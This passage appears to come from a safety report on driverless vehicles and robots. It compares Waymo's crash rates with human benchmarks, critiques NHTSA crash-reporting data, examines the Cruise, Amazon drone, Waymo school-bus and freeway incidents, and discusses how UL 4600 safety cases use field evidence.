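| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
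| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%, well outside the interval in the table.

The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected from human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected from human drivers, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car ahead but has less control over the car behind.

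The figure for serious injuries is less certain than it looks. Waymo's figures for December 2025 also imply a count of three, so the count did not rise over the next 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20 such crashes. Delay may be part of the reason, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms it, and lists the severity as unknown until it obtains the report. If five of these unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 86% instead of 95%.

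Cumulative totals are also slow to show a rising crash rate. Waymo's figures imply 156 injury crashes by the end of March and 27 more by the end of June. The earlier rate would have produced about 36 in those three months. Double that rate would have produced about 72, yet the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 78%. Waymo pools every software version in these totals because splitting them would leave fewer events in each group. The totals are therefore good evidence about the fleet's whole history but much weaker evidence about its latest update.

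### How 736 crashes became 64

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the same federal crash reports but decided which crashes to count based on their own reading of each report.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports from all companies, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
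| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation driving | 736 |
| Crashes that a person might have reported to police | 159 |
| Waymo crashes among these | 89 |
| Waymo crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

Duplicates were common because several companies often had to report the same crash. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, both filed a report for every Cruise incident. The researchers then dropped incidents that happened on private property or with a human driving, as well as events that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two incidents whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge.

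The researchers made the largest cut to the sample by asking whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known brand. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. This reduced the sample from 372 driverless Waymo crashes to 64, and the rate from 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of police-reported crashes, to 1.28. The researchers were confident about only 25 of the remaining crashes and classed the other 39 as "maybe". Counting only the 25 would have made Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human one, so including the doubtful cases was the cautious choice.

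As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at how often the reports mentioned police involvement, and found it in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They take this to mean that their method may overstate how many crashes reached the police. But those percentages work out to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion would change the result only from 68% lower to about 64% lower.

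The figures for human drivers came from police records and federal mileage estimates for the urban areas around the four cities where Waymo operated, again excluding freeways. The study gives an interval for the four cities combined, and the Poisson method gives an approximate interval for each city.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Waymo compared with humans | 95% interval |
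|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |

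Two crashes in Austin are too few to draw a conclusion from. The combined human rate mostly reflects Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drove most of the miles, while Waymo did about a third of its driving in San Francisco. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the benchmark to 3.84, but Waymo's rate is still 67% below that.

Some of the results by crash type are based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so there may be no real difference. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, compared with about two and a half expected at the human rate, which is no evidence either way.

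### Why the two sets of percentages differ

The IIHS figure of 68% covers crashes of every severity. For crashes with injuries, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

The two sources agree less closely on the underlying rates. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while IIHS reports 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo raises the human rate by adding an estimate of unreported crashes, while IIHS lowers the fleet's rate by removing crashes that a person would not have reported. In this case, the two methods give nearly the same ratio of fleet to human crash rates. The periods also differ, since the IIHS data end in 2024.

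The choice of area matters much more in some cities than in others. The table compares the two human benchmarks for injury crashes per million miles. It shows Waymo's benchmark both as published and without the 32% correction.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's, uncorrected | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
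| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The Waymo and IIHS benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times as high even without the correction, probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the same Waymo crash rate would be only 48% below the IIHS benchmark.

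Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a robotaxi that works downtown should be judged against the risks of driving downtown. But it depends on more modelling, which accounts for much of the claimed benefit in San Francisco. Waymo is still well ahead of human drivers on both benchmarks. Neither comparison is fully independent of Waymo, since IIHS also had to use the company's published mileage.

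Empty cars also lower the injury rates of driverless fleets. In about half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo car was empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the effect for driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise. Among the more severe crashes, 14% of those with an empty driverless car caused an injury, compared with 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those with human drivers. Jang attributes about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes to empty cars. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes. Empty cars therefore probably don't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

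### The Standing General Order and its missing mileage

Both comparisons use reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which dates from 2021. It requires named companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. At first, companies with driverless cars had to report almost any contact that caused or allegedly caused damage. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 narrowed this, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain:

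- Companies have five days to report a driverless-car crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow, or involves the car striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- They have until the middle of the following month to report other crashes with property damage, if they expect the damage to exceed \$1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the driverless car struck something.
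- Only one company has to report each crash, unless another has different information.

Under the new rules, a company may no longer have to report it when a human driver lightly bumps a stopped robotaxi. This brings the reports closer to what police receive about human drivers. A fall in the raw count after June 2025 could therefore come entirely from the rule change.

The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. In the IIHS sample, Cruise had 141 crashes and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had 53, but nobody can turn those counts into crash rates without mileage. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Reading every report by hand will also become impractical, because NHTSA now expects about 5,400 driverless-car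 crash reports a year, whereas the researchers sorted through 977 incidents from three and a half years.

In an April letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location, one record per crash, standard codes for damage and fewer redactions. NHTSA rejected the mileage request in May, two months before the study came out. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the order is an early-warning tool for finding defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA says that adding mileage would change the order's focus and create more work for companies. It says it can ask for mileage when it investigates, and that it will consider ways to make the published data easier to use. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give IIHS another chance to ask for these changes.

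NHTSA's position makes sense for defects that show up in a single crash, such as a car driving into a barrier it should have detected. It is less convincing for a gradual rise in the crash rate. The agency would need mileage to see the rise, but its current approach is to ask for mileage only after something else prompts an investigation. Companies already know how far their cars drive, so a monthly total for each city should not be hard to provide.

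### What the reports show without mileage

Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. If 10% of human crashes but only 4% of driverless ones involve a car turning across another's path, that type is under-represented among driverless crashes. This method works for every company that files reports, but it doesn't measure how often the cars crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

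Jang used a language model to sort the companies' written descriptions into the crash types used in national statistics, and compared driverless crashes from 2021–2024 with police-reported human ones. Under every definition of a reportable crash, the share of driverless crashes that happened while turning across another vehicle's path was less than half the human share, and the share that involved only one vehicle was 19% to 56% of the human share. These results fit Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The result for turning crashes is less certain because there is no direct way to check from the federal data how accurately the model identified them.

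Rear-end crashes provide a rough substitute for mileage. Each ordinary two-car rear-end crash has one striking driver and one struck driver, so the ratio of striking to being struck is 1 across all human drivers. If the chance of being struck depends mostly on how much a car drives, the number of times a fleet's cars are struck indicates the fleet's mileage. For driverless cars, the ratio was 0.12, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. Excluding the largest operator, it was 0.14, with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45. This method would make a fleet whose cars brake abruptly look safer than it is, because being hit from behind more often also lowers the ratio.

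Jang also found problems in the federal data that can mislead researchers. Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver in a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only crashes marked "none" will get 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Tows are a poor measure of severity, because companies often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself even if it has little damage. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, while the other party's vehicle needed one in 159.

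The written descriptions can mislead too. Jang tested the language model on 26 crashes in which contact data showed the automated car striking another vehicle, and it identified only 7 of them from the companies' accounts. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end comparison. The IIHS researchers relied on the same kind of account to decide which vehicle struck the other. Careful human readers may be harder to mislead than a language model, but the researchers had no other description of most crashes.

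### Other operators and other robots

Waymo is the only large driverless operator with enough published mileage for comparisons like these. California collects mileage from companies that test there, but pooling it does not give a useful measure of safety. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* calculates a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles from 23.4 million California miles. This rate cannot be compared with a human crash rate because the incidents include near misses and software faults, and some happened outside California.

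Insurance claims are another way to check a fleet's safety. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. Liability claims depend on who people think was at fault, so they don't measure how often vehicles are involved in crashes. Waymo also took part in this research.

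No operator of drones, delivery robots or humanoids is known to publish a comparable record. A company may announce how many deliveries its robots have made, but calculating a rate also requires a complete count of harmful events under a fixed definition. The Standing General Order does not provide that count, because it covers motor vehicles on public roads. Even with good counts, the human benchmark would be difficult to choose, because a delivery drone replaces a van or a bicycle on a different route, and a humanoid in a warehouse may share a job with people instead of replacing them. Waymo's results are therefore little help in estimating the risk from these machines. They also describe a whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars in confusing situations, rather than a learned policy working alone.

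### What a low crash rate leaves out

A fleet can have fewer crashes than human drivers and still not be safe enough. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate is hard to calculate.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about one, with a one-in-three chance of none. The fleet had none during that period, which is weak evidence of an advantage. Waymo's newer mileage total is only about the distance it would need to drive without a death to show that it beats the national death rate. The company does not yet report deaths separately because it considers the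 mileage too small.

The benchmarks also cover only part of the driving that a fleet may eventually do. Both comparisons exclude freeways, which accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS study areas. Waymo says it does not yet have enough freeway miles for a separate comparison, so the surface-street results offered little guidance on the freeway problems that led California to restrict its cars in November. None of the cities in the data has much snow. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, but human mileage is not available by time of day. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than people do, the comparison makes them look less safe relative to human drivers than they are.

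Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that does not lead to a collision. A car that passes a stopped school bus adds nothing to the crash rate if no child is crossing. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide without touching it. The comparison is still fair, because police records also omit human drivers who cause a crash this way.

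A crash rate also would not count the harm if a driverless car delayed an ambulance. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies, so it has to learn about such behaviour from complaints, news reports and its own investigations.

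## Investigations of failures in service

Unlike a crash rate, which counts collisions, an investigation traces one failure back to its cause. The table compares four cases, two of them from Waymo.

| Case | What the robots did | Who noticed first | Assumption that failed | Check on the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | A car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it | People at the scene | Pulling over after a collision is safe | No driverless service followed |
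| Amazon MK30 drones, December 2024 | Two drones shut off their motors in the air | Amazon, at its test site | The height sensor works in rain | Deliveries resumed after a software update |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026 | Cars drove past buses that were loading or unloading children | Waymo's monitoring and a television station | New prediction software would not change behaviour near buses | Schools kept reporting incidents |
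| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Cars drove into closed lanes | Waymo, in April | Cars recognise a closure and stay out | Cars entered another closure in November |

### Cruise: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. According to Luu's notes on the investigation report, it then started moving again with her stuck underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

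The second movement was a fallback maneuver. After a collision, the car could make an emergency stop or pull out of traffic, and it chose to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, traced the choice to three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and incorrectly determined its own position.

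All three were errors in the state estimate, and every guarantee about a fallback depends on that estimate being correct. A monitor that checked only the road ahead would probably have approved the manoeuvre, since the person at risk was under the car. Staying still after every collision would have prevented this injury, but a stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance. The designer has to decide how low the estimated probability that someone is trapped must be before the car moves.

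Cruise had the car's recordings, but regulators depended on Cruise to tell them what had happened. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that the DMV had acted partly because the company did not disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved again and dragged the woman.

The fullest public account is a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a redacted version of Exponent's technical findings attached. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and GM. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. It is still useful on how the failure happened, because those findings reflect badly on the client, but it is less reliable on how far responsibility extended beyond Cruise.

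Cruise recalled its collision software in November 2023. Engineers can replay a recorded crash in simulation to check that new software would have kept the car still. Such a replay can't show how the car would handle a different crash, such as one with a cyclist beneath a rear wheel. Resuming driverless service might have provided some evidence of that, but GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business at the end of 2024 without doing so.

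### Amazon: a backup that rain could not fool

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed in rain at the company's test site in Oregon in December 2024. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the rain had caused false readings from the lidar that measures the drones' height. The software registered a landing and shut off the motors while the drones were still in the air. A change to the sensor software had reportedly made such readings more likely. The MK30 also lacked a switch that an earlier model had used to detect contact with the ground. Amazon denied that removing the switch had caused the crashes.

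If the reported account is right, each change weakened something the other depended on. Making the lidar software more sensitive is less risky when a switch must also confirm the landing, and removing the switch is less risky when the lidar rarely makes mistakes. A review that considered the changes one at a time could have approved both. The switch was valuable because rain can't trigger it, so it was unlikely to fail at the same time as the lidar.

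The second crash added little information about how often the fault would occur, because both drones had the same sensors and software and flew in the same weather.

Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them that spring after updating the software. This repair is easier to check than most, since engineers can repeatedly fly the updated drones in rain or spray water on the sensor. A driverless-car company can't as easily recreate every possible arrangement of a school bus, children and other traffic.

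### Waymo and school buses: a fix that left incidents behind

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers generally have to wait. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses while the arm was still out, after first stopping or slowing down.

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users meant to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path.

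The feature caused this behaviour only after the update changed the predictions and produced a fault in how the feature used them. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but on earlier software.

#### Who noticed the fault

Through field monitoring, Waymo found that one of its cars had slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus on 22 September and then carried on. Waymo only later identified this as the first known case of the fault. NHTSA learned of the problem from the media. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a bus from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, near children who were getting off. This also happened on 22 September, but the two descriptions differ, so they may concern separate events.

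NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October. It had only one incident on record, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged that similar incidents had likely happened before. Waymo told NHTSA that its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event.

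Waymo's monitoring therefore worked, but it was slow compared with how fast a fleet can repeat a mistake. In those eight weeks, its cars drove about 16 million miles, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. The company reported no collisions.

#### What happened after the fix

By then, Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In an email on 24 November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December, after its safety board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

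Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said at the time that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools. The school district disagreed. According to Wessling's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (2025), five of the district's 19 incidents came after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the update, which took Waymo 12 days to install. But Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that a 20th citation also followed Waymo's announcement.

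An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different mechanism. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, reported the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

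The November fix changed how the software chose between waiting for a bus and getting out of its way. In January the car did wait, but a person gave the wrong answer to its request for help. A test of the repaired software could therefore have succeeded while cars continued to pass buses. The incident also exposes a weakness in using people as a fallback, because the request came at the right moment but the system let one mistaken answer override what the car's cameras showed. A safer rule might require a second opinion before a car passes anything that resembles a school bus, although that would leave more cars waiting in the road.

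The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in early 2026. Waymo will probably have replaced its software many times by then.

#### What "most incidents came after the fix" means

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents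 It Counted Came After the...* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

Most of the incidents could have come after the fix simply because that period was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, which is about 18 million miles at two million a week. Nearly a year passed between the fix and the recall query. Excluding ten weeks of summer holidays and assuming an average of three million miles a week, that is about 120 million miles. On these figures, about 87% of the incidents would have come after the fix if it had made no difference.

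The table uses these rough mileages and an invented total of 30 incidents. In every row, most incidents came after the fix, whatever happened to the rate.

| Incidents before the fix | Incidents after the fix | Change in the rate per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | 83% lower |
| 4 | 26 | About the same |
| 2 | 28 | About twice as high |

The calculation assumes that NHTSA looked equally hard for incidents in both periods and counted them up to November 2026. If its count ended earlier, or included incidents from before September 2025, the figures would change. People may also have reported more incidents once the problem was in the news.

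Waymo's claim about citations is some evidence of improvement. The 12 citations it linked to the original fault came within 50 days, or about 1.7 a week. There were roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026, so at the old weekly rate, Waymo would have received about 34 citations. Chance alone would almost never reduce that to zero. But the claim comes from Waymo. A citation also requires somebody to record the incident and an authority to act on it, so the number of buses passed could have fallen by less than the number of citations.

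### Waymo on freeways: closures that looked different

Waymo had problems on freeways several times within a year. The dates up to June come from the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the November dates come from regulators and news reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
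| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs a software fix |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
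| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs showing that the ramps were closed. One car made the mistake on 11 April, and five more made it on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began to review all six cases on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. That was a sensible response to planned construction, because an operator can often find out about closures beforehand and route cars around them.

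In the May failure, by contrast, the cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, either because they did not recognise the construction zone or because they gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second explanation would make the failure similar to Cruise's pull-over and the school-bus fault, where the car created a worse danger by following a rule with a reasonable purpose. To find this kind of failure, engineers have to test a rule in situations where it conflicts with another, not just on its own.

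#### The June fix

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Slowing the car is a useful backup because it limits the harm when the car has failed to stay out of a construction zone.

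On 17 June, NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) and described the remedy as still under development. That description reflected a report from 12 June, and Waymo had begun installing the update on 16 June. Freeway driving began to return on 25 June, four days before the last vehicle received the new software. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) says freeway service resumed in late July, so the return may have been gradual. Waymo's recall report describes the software changes but doesn't include test results or the rate at which vehicles entered closures, so outsiders can't use it to judge how strong the evidence for resuming was.

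Nineteen weeks passed between 25 June and the entries near Burlingame. This gap was weak evidence that the fix had improved the cars, particularly without a count of how many closures they had encountered. Waymo had begun freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025, and its recall report lists no entry into a closure before April, so about five months had also passed before the first known failures.

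#### California's ban and Waymo's response

The DMV concluded that Waymo's freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions before the November incidents, so the agency was responding partly to the failure of those earlier measures. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations. The DMV gave no timetable.

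Waymo said the Route 101 entries caused no injuries or collisions. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It still paused driverless freeway trips everywhere, but kept testing with specialists behind the wheel. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that five of the company's 13 operating areas had freeway driving.

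The incidents were rare compared with the half a million trips Waymo provides each week, though most of those trips don't involve a freeway closure. "Isolated" is a poor description of seven cars making the same kind of mistake in one day. Because the cars share software, several can misread the same closure, whereas six other human drivers are unlikely to follow one who misreads it. These mistakes also endanger road workers, who are on foot and rely on the cones to keep traffic away.

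The shared software also makes the incidents hard to count. The DMV described the three Burlingame entries as one incident, whereas The Machine Record places them on separate occasions. Separate entries would suggest a more general weakness, rather than an unusual scene in which three cars entered one badly marked closure on the same night.

According to The Machine Record's summary of press reports, Waymo was still developing the remedy for the closed-lane recall in late November, but had already installed an update for the other recall, which concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Waymo described the recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety. By issuing them, it also in effect acknowledged that the June fix had not covered every way a car could enter a closed lane.

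### How to check a software fix in service

Before releasing a fix, engineers usually test it by replaying the recorded failures and many variations of them. This can confirm that they have removed the cause they found, but not that the dangerous behaviour has no other cause. In Austin, for example, the same behaviour also occurred because a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. After release, engineers should therefore count every time a car passes a stopped bus or enters a closed lane, whatever the reason.

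To turn that count into a rate, the operator also needs the number of opportunities to fail. Miles are a poor measure of this because most involve no school bus and no closure. NHTSA asked for a better measure in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), telling Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The agency also asked for the exact software version in each incident, the role of remote assistance, and how Waymo first learned of it. With complete answers, an analyst could compare the failure rate per bus encounter before and after the update.

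Suppose cars on the old software wrongly passed one in every 1,000 stopped buses. By the $3/r$ rule for a record with no failures, 3,000 encounters without a failure would support the claim that the new software fails less often. Showing that it fails at most a tenth as often would take 30,000. A large fleet could probably reach 3,000 bus encounters quickly during term time, but freeway closures are rarer, and many cars may pass the same closure.

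During the 12 days Waymo took to install its school-bus fix, the fleet drove about 3.4 million miles. If cars with the new software drove half of those miles, they would have received about 1.5 citations at the old rate, so there was a 23% chance of seeing none even if the fix did nothing. Waymo had better data than citations, since its monitoring can find events that no police officer sees, but an outside authority relying on citations could have learned little before the whole fleet had the update.

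The search for failures also has to stay the same before and after a software update. Once a fault becomes public, schools look for it, police issue more citations and engineers review more recordings, all of which can make a successful fix look like a failure. A failed fix can look successful if people stop reporting because they think the company has solved the problem. An operator can avoid both errors by running the same automatic search over all its logs from before and after the update. It can also have people review a sample of the encounters that the search did not flag, because the update might add a new kind of failure that a search designed around the old one would miss.

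Finally, the operator should decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the update or restrict the service. Otherwise, the operator can easily treat each new failure as a separate problem that needs another small fix. Each of Waymo's freeway repairs may have been reasonable given what its engineers had just learned, but between April and November the company had to restrict freeway driving three times.

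### Which failures become cases

One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and it can show how, such as when a car waiting for a school bus treated itself as being in the bus's way. It can also reveal a warning that people missed or were slow to act on, such as when one car entered a closure in Phoenix eight days before five others did.

Estimating how often a failure happens from such cases is much harder, because the number of known cases depends on who is looking. If a fleet operates for $n$ miles, fails at a rate of $r$ per mile, and has a probability $q$ that someone notices and reports each failure, the expected number of reported failures is

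$$n \times r \times q$$

If outsiders notice half of one fleet's failures and 1% of another's, the first fleet will appear to fail 50 times as often, even if both have the same mileage and failure rate.

For the Austin school buses, $q$ was unusually high. The bus in the January incident had cameras to record vehicles that ignore its stop arms, and the district had already been reporting Waymo's cars to the authorities. A district without cameras might have had as many violations and documented none. The five human drivers who passed the same bus in January appear in the NTSB's account only because a Waymo car was there. That doesn't excuse the Waymo car, but it shows how much more attention a driverless car attracts than a human driver for the same violation.

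Unlike driverless cars, some robots work out of public view. If a warehouse robot nearly hits a worker, the only record may be in its owner's logs, and a household robot's mistake may never be reported outside the home. The lack of well-known investigations into these robots is therefore poor evidence that they fail less often than driverless cars.

Severity also affects which failures are investigated. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre became famous because a woman was under the car. Nobody investigates the occasions when the same manoeuvre safely clears a road after a minor bump, so the case alone can't show whether pulling over did more harm than good across the fleet. Answering that would require data on every collision after which a car moved, and an estimate of what would have happened if it had stayed still.

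Companies also control much of the evidence about causes. Waymo wrote the explanations in its recall reports, and Cruise chose who would investigate its crash. NHTSA can make a company hand over data, and its December 2025 request covered almost everything an analyst would need to judge the school-bus fix. But the public version of the recall query conceals the total number of incidents, so for now people outside the agency and the company can't calculate the incident rate.

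## Standards and laws on collecting and using field evidence

In the school-bus and freeway cases, Waymo held most of the evidence about what went wrong. Safety standards describe how a company should use such evidence, and laws determine what it must report and who can take its robots out of service.

The best-known standard for collecting and using field evidence is UL 4600, which the standards organisation UL issued for light road vehicles in 2020. UL also lists mining machines, farm machines and light drones among the standard's uses.

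### How UL 4600 keeps a safety case current

UL 4600 lists the topics that a company must address in its safety case, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk or a test that a robot must pass. The company then argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this gives the people who write the case latitude to decide what "safe" means. A company could follow the standard carefully and still defend a weak target.

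Every claim in the safety case depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, so engineers attach safety performance indicators (SPIs) to the claims to detect when one is no longer true. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, stress that a measurement without a threshold is not an SPI. For example, a camera's rate of missed pedestrians becomes an SPI only when engineers decide how many misses the rest of the system can tolerate. If a measurement goes beyond the threshold, the claim is false and engineers have to revisit the argument.

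*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that a claim in a safety case can be false even when all its indicators look normal, and that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all.

After a breach, engineers look for the cause and may change the safety case, the robot or the way the company operates it. Operating restrictions range from a lower speed to grounding the fleet. Ratiu and colleagues add that a larger fleet leaves less time to respond, since it will repeat the mistake sooner.

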